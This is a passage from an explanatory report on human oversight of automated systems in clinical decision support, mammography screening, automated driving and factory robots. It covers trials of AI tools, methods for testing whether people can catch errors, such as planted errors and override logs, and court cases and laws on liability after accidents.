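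During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights suspicious areas in the video raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly by helping doctors find small adenomas.

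Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

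The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The association remained after statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but that adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. The doctors may have lost skill, or merely become less attentive without the familiar highlights. Regular practice without AI would help with lost skill, while inattention might need only a reminder at the start of each unassisted procedure.

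If the decline is real, its importance depends on how often the software is unavailable. A clinic that uses the software in every procedure could gain more from the assistance than it loses from doctors' weaker unassisted skill. The loss matters most when the software fails or misses an adenoma, because the clinic then depends on the doctor.

### Software that speaks up only when something looks wrong

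Most of these problems arise when the clinician sees the software's opinion first. One alternative is for the clinician to decide first and the software to interrupt only if the decision looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of such a system at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there.

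The tool, AI Consult, sends the record to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

Setting the threshold for red took a lot of work. The tool at first flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda had to make it more lenient. If an alert arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, changing the plan was awkward, so the developers cut the average response time to under three seconds. An earlier version that clinicians had to request was used in only about 60% of visits.

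Penda randomly assigned half its clinicians to use the tool, ran it invisibly for the rest, and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of the notes. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors 13% less common. In the first month the tool brought little benefit, and both groups left red alerts unresolved about equally often. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group.

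The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, the opposite of what happened in the Polish colonoscopy study. The proportion of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the other group. However, some clinicians may simply have learned to write notes that avoided alerts.

The reviewing doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits in which the tool's final result for treatment was green, meaning it raised no alert. They also found no clinically meaningful error in 32% of the treatment plans left in red, so clinicians were sometimes right to ignore the alert. The reviewers agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

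A later trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics and measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but neither result shows a reliable difference. Clinicians who had the tool again recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes.

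In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. In this setting, disregarding good advice was therefore a greater danger than following bad advice.

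Unlike the earlier study, this trial included no incentives for using the tool, which makes it a fairer guide to ordinary use but may also have reduced the benefit. Few treatments failed in either group, so the trial could not rule out a small improvement. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. However, one clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

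### Second readers and clear cases

Breast screening allows other arrangements because two radiologists already read each mammogram in many European programmes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI: replacing one radiologist as an independent reader, sorting examinations by risk, and acting as an assistant that radiologists consult while they decide. The last of these influences the radiologist's judgement most.

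Software influences a radiologist much less when the two assess each examination separately at first. A Swedish study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement on 55,581 women. One radiologist plus software identified 261 cancers, and two radiologists identified 250. Radiologists discussed the suspicious examinations before recalling anyone, so people still resolved disagreements.

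In the MASAI trial, software sorted mammography examinations by risk score. It sent those with the highest scores to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. This saves time, and a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Sorting can still influence radiologists, who know that cancer is less common in the low-risk group and may read those images less carefully.

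In a German study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025), software labelled clearly normal examinations and alerted radiologists if they were about to dismiss one it had classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 among the 260,739 women screened with AI support, compared with 5.7 per 1,000 among women screened without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the women may explain part of the gain.

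The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found another 20 cancers, about 1% of those found with AI support, in examinations that the software had labelled normal. These 20 roughly measure what people added in such cases. If the software had decided those cases alone, the women would have waited for symptoms or their next screening. The true number of missed cancers could be higher, because a "normal" label may have made the radiologists look less carefully.

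| Arrangement | Who forms the first judgement? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as adviser (Goh and colleagues) | The doctor, who may consult the model at any point | No significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning |
| Safety net in Kenya | The clinician | Fewer errors in the notes, no significant change in treatment failure |
| Software as second reader in Sweden | Radiologist and software separately | 261 cancers found, compared with 250 by two radiologists |
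| Software that sorts mammograms (MASAI) | The software assigns the risk, then one or two radiologists read | 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0, and 44% less reading |
| Safety net and sorting in Germany | Software labels clear cases, the radiologist reads and the software checks | 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 |

The eye-screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018 makes screening decisions without a specialist. The same approach would be dangerous for sepsis, where a missed case can become fatal within hours.

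The screening results favour arrangements that keep some human judgement independent of the software, but the tasks in these studies differ too much to credit the arrangement alone. Mammograms have a fairly narrow range of possible findings, and radiologists can discuss a disagreement before contacting the patient. A clinical officer with a queue of patients has neither advantage. None of these studies tested whether the same software had different effects when clinicians saw its output before recording their own opinion rather than after.

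## How can one test whether a person is able to intervene?

A technician can check in a minute that a robot's stop button works, but it takes an experiment with people to find out whether a worker would press it in time, and only when necessary. Testing whether a nurse would reject a wrong sepsis score also requires such an experiment.

### What the person needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive from this purpose the four conditions that Langer and colleagues adopted in their 2025 seminar report.

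- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, nor does an override that everybody else ignores.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which interventions are available and what each would do. They don't need to know everything.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars may lack it if the job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
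- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and weighs it sensibly against other interests.

These are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough, so a tester has to set a threshold for each use.

Formal authority to intervene is a poor guide to whether a person can do so in practice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who read only the formal rules would not have found these obstacles.

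Intentions are harder to test, but an experiment by the European Commission's research centre came close. Some of the 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals who took part received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, others from a system without that design, and others received none. The participants showed no preference for the fair recommendations and tended to put their company's interests first. A hospital short of beds might find something similar if it tested how readily its staff accept low risk scores.

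When somebody fails to correct an error, the tester also needs to know why. For example, software might recommend too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the doctor might approve it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five preconditions for monitoring and intervening, which work well as a list of questions to ask in such a case.

| Question | Possible finding | Remedy |
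|---|---|---|
| Was the information available? | The kidney test was in a different program | Show it beside the dose |
| Did the doctor notice it? | It was in small grey type | Change the display |
| Did the doctor interpret it correctly? | The doctor thought the value was normal | Show the normal range |
| Was the doctor able to act? | Only a consultant could change the dose | Change the permissions |
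| Was it feasible at the time? | A change required a long phone call | Simplify the procedure |

The seminar report by Langer and colleagues groups the practical influences on oversight into technical design, human factors (such as workload and training) and context (such as time and clear duties). Some of these can either help or harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability may make overseers more attentive, but that having to file a report after each override may stop them from overriding. A hospital could test this by requiring the report on only some wards.

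### Does the check reduce errors?

As the previous section showed, a check reduces errors only if the person corrects more outputs than they spoil. A test therefore has to measure two rates: d, the share of the system's errors that the person corrects, and f, the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules.

Suppose software makes 1,000 dose recommendations and 50 are wrong. A doctor corrects 30 of the 50, which is better than most radiologists did in the mammography experiment, but also makes 4% of the 950 correct recommendations wrong, which adds 38 errors. With the 20 errors the doctor left uncorrected, the total is 58, eight more than the software made alone.

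A test that used only wrong recommendations would have shown a success rate of 60% and missed the 38 new errors. Testers need to include many correct outputs, both to detect such errors and because people who see mostly errors become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Even 1,000 cases would be too few to show whether this doctor helps. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about six fewer errors to 22 more. The test would need roughly 3,000 cases to show that a difference of this size was probably not due to chance.

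Errors also differ in severity, which can reverse the result. In this example, the check reduces total harm if the average error the doctor corrects is more than 1.27 times (38 divided by 30) as harmful as the average error the doctor introduces. If the doctor catches dangerous overdoses and introduces short delays, the check is clearly worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Testers should decide how to weigh the errors before they see the results, or they could choose weights that favour their product.

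The weights given to unnecessary and missed interventions depend on the machine. A factory can accept many unnecessary stops of the robot arm because each one only reduces production somewhat, while a worker may lose a finger if a necessary stop is missed. On a motorway, unnecessary hard braking can itself cause a crash.

### How the three fields test people

Medical devices have the most direct tests. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group, such as 15 nurses and 15 doctors. They carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions and without help. The testers then investigate each mistake and near miss rather than simply applying a pass mark.

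Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one participant will make the mistake. If it misleads one in 100, the chance is only 14%. Fifteen people are also too few to measure d or f precisely. A test of whether nurses can operate the software correctly shows whether they would disagree with it only if the developer includes some wrong outputs.

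Most evidence on whether drivers can intervene in automated cars comes from simulator experiments, where researchers can stage the same dangerous situation for every driver. A test track adds real movement but limits researchers to obstacles that are safe to hit. The requirements of UN Regulation No. 157 described earlier concentrate on the car, which must warn the driver in time and stop if nobody responds. That is reasonable for a driver who does nothing, but it doesn't cover a driver who takes over and steers into the next lane.

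Robot cells depend least on tests of people. Engineers measure how long the arm takes to stop with its heaviest load, and place force sensors where it could trap a hand. In their calculations, they assume that the worker walks at a fixed speed. The results are repeatable and don't depend on anyone's skill, but they don't cover maintenance and jam clearing, during which many of the Korean accidents happened. To test operators on these tasks, a factory could safely disconnect the motors, leave the display on, and ask ten operators to clear a jam while production is behind schedule. It could then count how many stop the robot properly before they start.

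Few developers study such pressures. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 safety projects in fields that included healthcare, driving and manufacturing. Only one, on software for an ambulance service, used a method to study the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to find out how tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation affected one another. In one of the driving projects, researchers trained a neural network to predict how drivers would take over and called the result human-centred. Preston and colleagues object that involving users in an evaluation is not enough to make it human-centred.

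### Planted errors

The fewer mistakes a system makes, the longer it takes to learn whether people catch them. If software errs once in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 50,000 cases to collect 50 errors. The hospital can test its staff much faster by planting errors.

Airports routinely test their security screeners this way. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. EDPS recommends this approach for keeping overseers alert, but gives no figures on whether screeners then find more real weapons.

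There is good laboratory evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is the problem planted images are meant to solve. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Planted images make targets more common, which should reduce misses unless screeners learn to recognise the fakes.

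AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency, proposes a similar "forced error" mode for AI systems. In its example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the hospital uses it in training and before the system goes live.

AESIA allows the mode only in test environments, because an error planted during real use could cause an actual one. This is sensible for insulin, but doctors who know they are in a test will probably look harder, so the result is likely to be a best case. Airports can test people during real work because the software reveals the fake before anybody acts on it. A hospital could add fictional patients to a nurse's list if the software blocked any treatment orders for them, although the nurse would have less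 time for real patients. For the sepsis alert, the most informative fictional patient would have sepsis but trigger no alert, since nurses already see plenty of false alarms.

Planted errors can also serve as training. EDPS cites research in which experiencing a system's failures directly reduced automation bias. Sterz and colleagues, however, describe the benefits of training and similar measures as inconsistent. Training could also make people overrule more correct outputs, so an evaluation needs to measure f as well as d.

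### Override logs and drills

AESIA also wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. Such a log is cheap and covers real work but, as with overridden drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't show whether people are using good judgement. EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose a system like this is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and officers overrule it 50 times:

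| Which outputs the officers overrule | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| Exactly the 50 wrong ones | 0 |
| 50 at random | About 95 |
| 50 correct ones | 100 |

The officers agree with the system 95% of the time in every row. To tell these situations apart, reviewers have to check accepted outputs as well as overruled ones. In the dosing example, the doctor's 68 overrides are easy to find, but the 20 uncorrected errors are among 932 accepted recommendations. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about two of these errors.

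EDPS suggests reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but reviewers must then correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate d. If there is time, the person can also record a judgement before seeing the system's output. The log then shows how often the output led the person to change a right answer to a wrong one.

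Drills are useful for testing how people would respond to events that have never happened and so do not appear in logs. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but practice may prepare them mainly for the version they expect. In a 2013 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were slower and much more variable.

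Drills should therefore vary and, where safe, come without warning. A company with driverless taxis could send its remote agents hundreds of simulated requests, modelled on those from the San Francisco power cut, and measure how long the cars wait. A hospital could run a ward for one shift as if the sepsis software had failed, while a colleague elsewhere keeps watching the alerts.

### From a legal duty to a list of documents

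The AI Act's rule on testing leaves open whether a checklist is enough or the provider has to measure how well people catch errors. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches. Checklists need few resources, but an oversight arrangement can pass one and still not work. Experiments require expertise, their results may not apply to another setting, and they may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff.

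One suggested solution is to use a checklist first and an experiment if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The Polish advisers, for example, would have passed an item on whether they had the authority to override. Where an error could kill somebody, it would be safer to require at least a small experiment regardless of the checklist result.

AESIA's guide to Article 14 shows how easily a test can be reduced to documentation. Of the 32 items of documentation it lists, 16 concern how the system meets other requirements of the AI Act, such as data quality and cybersecurity, and eight are manuals for the monitoring interface. Only one concerns the forced-error mode, and it covers manuals describing the mode, with no mention of results. Elsewhere, AESIA tells the deployer to analyse how people responded, so a hospital that follows the whole guide would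 have the figures, but an inspector who relied on the list would not see them.

AESIA could fix this by adding an item for the number of people tested, their values of d and f, and the thresholds set beforehand. It could do so in its planned update of the guide to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

The guide also recommends that a person validate each action in most high-risk uses, which may not be feasible. In the insulin example, a doctor validates each dose. Many automated pumps adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day for each patient, so a doctor could validate each dose only for a pump that doses much less often.

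### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such duties can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies then give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm as long as somebody signs off on each decision.

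The EDPS similarly warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying defective systems. It adds that developers may test less thoroughly if they assume people will catch the errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. The provider relied on oncologists to notice these errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

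Green's argument is strongest where people assess a score or a recommendation, as judges, welfare officials and many clinicians do, and weaker for a worker who stops a visibly jammed robot. Good design can also help people intervene well. Sterz and colleagues describe software that proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, and in certain tasks this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate.

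Green largely supports a legal requirement to prove that oversight works. He does not want governments to abandon human judgement or ban algorithms. Before using an algorithm, he proposes, an agency would have to justify it in writing, present evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain approval through public review. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a private factory, where an outside assessor could examine the evidence instead.

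If the evidence shows that human oversight does not work, Green would keep the algorithm out of human decision-making. But if the software is accurate enough, as the FDA judged the eye-screening software to be, it may be better to remove the human check and hold the software to a stricter standard. Similarly, a robot's protective stop has to work whether or not a worker reacts.

Cost is the main objection to requiring proof that a person can intervene. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry about the burden on small businesses, and a rural hospital could hardly run a test with 3,000 cases. But the provider could run the large study, and the hospital could test its own staff with 20 planted errors. If they caught only two, their true detection rate would very probably be below a third, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

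EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations disclose the results of their oversight tests. Hospitals could then compare two sepsis alert systems by how often each was right and how often nurses caught its mistakes.

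## Who answers when the person did not intervene?

When an automated system fails, the nearest person may get the blame even if they could do little to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology instead.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters where the accident began.

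Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and they could, in principle, have intervened.

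Elish writes about public blame and leaves legal liability aside, so court cases test a stronger claim than hers.

### The Uber operator

The prosecution that followed the Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down, partly fits her description. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Fortune (2019) reported, and asked the police to investigate the operator further.

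Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Because of the plea, no jury decided between these accounts.

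Vasquez had some control over the risk, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake or swerve. But Uber had more, because it had disabled the car's emergency braking and supervised its operators poorly. Elish's claim is therefore a weak defence of Vasquez but a much stronger criticism of an outcome in which only she faced criminal charges. Uber did face some consequences, as it settled with the victim's family.

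### A jury divides the fault

In a Florida case, the manufacturer also had to answer. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla argued that he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

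On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to a Marquette University Law School blog. The jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, or $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

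Tesla's marketing was part of the case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video with text saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Telling customers that they are hardly needed makes it harder for a company to argue that they should have been paying attention.

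In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November it was still urging the appeal court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side answers that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

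The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that it has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because the jury was dividing responsibility for one crash, while punitive damages concern how badly a company behaved towards everyone its product put at risk. The size of the award is easier to attack. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Such a cap would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to around $170 million.

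If the verdict is upheld, it will show that a jury can blame an inattentive driver and still hold the manufacturer responsible for making inattention more likely. It does not show that juries protect people who had little control, because McGee was speeding with his eyes off the road and the jury assigned him the larger share of the blame.

### Shielding the user in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes the person in the driver's seat a "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. This is roughly the fallback user of a level 3 car. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), users-in-charge commit no offence through the way the car drives itself, but they still have a driver's other duties, such as being fit to drive.

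A user's protection from liability ends if the car issues a takeover request and the time allowed for taking over runs out. Suppose a car requests a takeover at 14:02:10, its authorised period is ten seconds, and the user keeps watching a film. The user is not liable if the car breaks the speed limit at 14:02:15, but generally is if it does so at 14:02:25, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation. Users also lose the protection if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. A user who takes over is not liable for the consequences of what the car did earlier, as long as they drive to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

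Users who rely on this protection must prove that the car was driving itself and that the period had not ended. They can hardly do so without the car's records, so drivers need access to the recorder as much as investigators do. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about insurers, who need to know who was in control before they can settle a claim.

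Responsibility for how the car drives passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". A journey with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains. The operator handles tasks other than driving, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would ask whether the driving system malfunctioned and why the operator let the lorry out. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

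The immunity does not protect anyone yet, because it covers only authorised vehicles and the authorisation scheme has not opened. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless it is authorised or officially listed as able to drive itself. Parliament still has to approve the safety principles the government will use to judge vehicles.

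Uber launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026 with the British developer Wayve. Its cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, not the new permits, and those licences legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Like Vasquez, that driver watches a system that does most of the driving, but the driver does not have the Act's immunity.

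### Doctors who follow or reject advice

The United States has no general rule that doctors must follow software or must ignore it. A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the injury. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether their opinion withstands logical analysis. A doctor can therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

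Nicholson Price and colleagues pointed out in the medical journal JAMA in 2019 that this makes software legally safest for a doctor to follow when it confirms standard care. A doctor who follows its recommendation of an unusual dose takes a legal risk, even if that dose would suit the patient better. This may change as the tools spread, because a competent doctor might then be expected to use them.

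Software makers have more protection. Many American courts treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary", so a maker that has adequately warned the doctor about a device need not warn the patient. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a device that has been through the FDA's full approval process. Most software takes an easier route to market, so it does not get this second protection. Even so, the clinician is often the most obvious person to sue.

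In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient was harmed. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised departing from standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual advice than the legal analysis suggests.

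Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer had failed in their duty of care.

| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The software missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The software missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
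| The software found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The software found it, the radiologist disagreed, and how often its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct alert, but agreeing with the software did not reliably protect the radiologist compared with using no software. Telling participants how often the software's alerts were wrong removed the harsher judgment in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the lung cancer case. Participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or deliberate, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts, and the comparisons between groups are more informative.

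Jurors also see a misleading sample of decisions. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is usually right, but patients do not sue over correct dismissals. The cases that reach court involve the rare alerts that were correct and were dismissed. Clinicians who fear such a lawsuit may follow every alert, which protects them but exposes patients to needless treatment. Hospitals that record how often their software is wrong could show those records to a jury.

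### Robot makers, integrators and employers

At least three parties answer for the robot arm at the bench. The maker answers for faults in the arm, such as a brake that fails. The integrator, which combines the arm with a gripper and safeguards, answers for hazards in the layout, such as a post against which the arm can trap someone. The employer answers for how people work there, including whether a supervisor switches off the scanner to save time.

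Factory law gives workers more protection from blame than traffic law gives drivers. Under the EU's framework directive on workplace safety, the employer remains responsible even though workers have safety obligations of their own. In the United States, workers' compensation pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, but generally prevents employees from suing their employer for negligence. Injured workers therefore tend to sue the robot's maker or integrator, even if the employer had more control over the danger.

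In January 1979 Robert Williams became the first person known to have been killed by an industrial robot. He had climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to fetch parts by hand because the automated retrieval system was not working properly, and a robot vehicle in the rack struck him. His family sued the system's maker, Litton Industries, over the system's design and the company's failure to warn of the danger. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

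The jury held the company responsible for a system that could hit a person doing a foreseeable job, although a prosecutor might have stressed that Williams entered the robot's working area. One old verdict cannot show how courts usually decide, but in this case the jury did not blame the person nearest to the machine. It probably helped that Williams was the victim, whereas Vasquez had harmed somebody else.

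### A duty to explain after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue the maker in all three fields. It covers products, explicitly including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Proving the defect and its link to the harm is still difficult if the evidence is inside a neural network.

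Suppose a patient's lactate doubles overnight, the sepsis alert does not go off, and he loses a foot. Even if the AI Act gives him no right to an explanation, he could proceed under the directive as follows.

1. He presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the laboratory results and the missing alert.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets, but it can require the maker to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand.
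3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must still show that what he wants the court to presume is likely.
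5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

This works as a duty to explain because silence and incomprehensible answers both put the maker at a disadvantage. A maker that can rerun its software on the patient's data and show why it gave no alert has a much better chance of rebutting a presumption than one that can't. The third step may also help enforce the AI Act's oversight rules once they apply. The patient could argue that the maker breached a mandatory requirement by not designing the alert so that nurses could oversee it effectively, though courts have not yet decided whether that argument works.

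Under the directive, the maker also remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm. The software company could not pay less on the grounds that a nurse should have noticed the patient's condition. In the Florida crash, this rule would have made Tesla liable to the victims for the full $129 million, and Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that from McGee. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and it lets courts reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so a worker who reached past a guard might receive less.

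National law still governs claims against the hospital or the nurse. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help victims prove that the makers or users of an AI system were at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Attention or control?

One argument for holding the operator liable is that people are more attentive when they have something to lose. If drivers knew that the manufacturer would pay for every crash, some would watch films in level 2 cars. This argument works for deliberate choices, such as an operator deciding not to stream a programme or a technician deciding to take the key before entering the cell.

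The threat of prosecution works much less well for lapses. It does not prevent the loss of attention that Bainbridge described, and it would probably not have helped the experienced radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions. Liability might even make clinicians worse at overseeing software, if agreeing with the software is the safest course for them.

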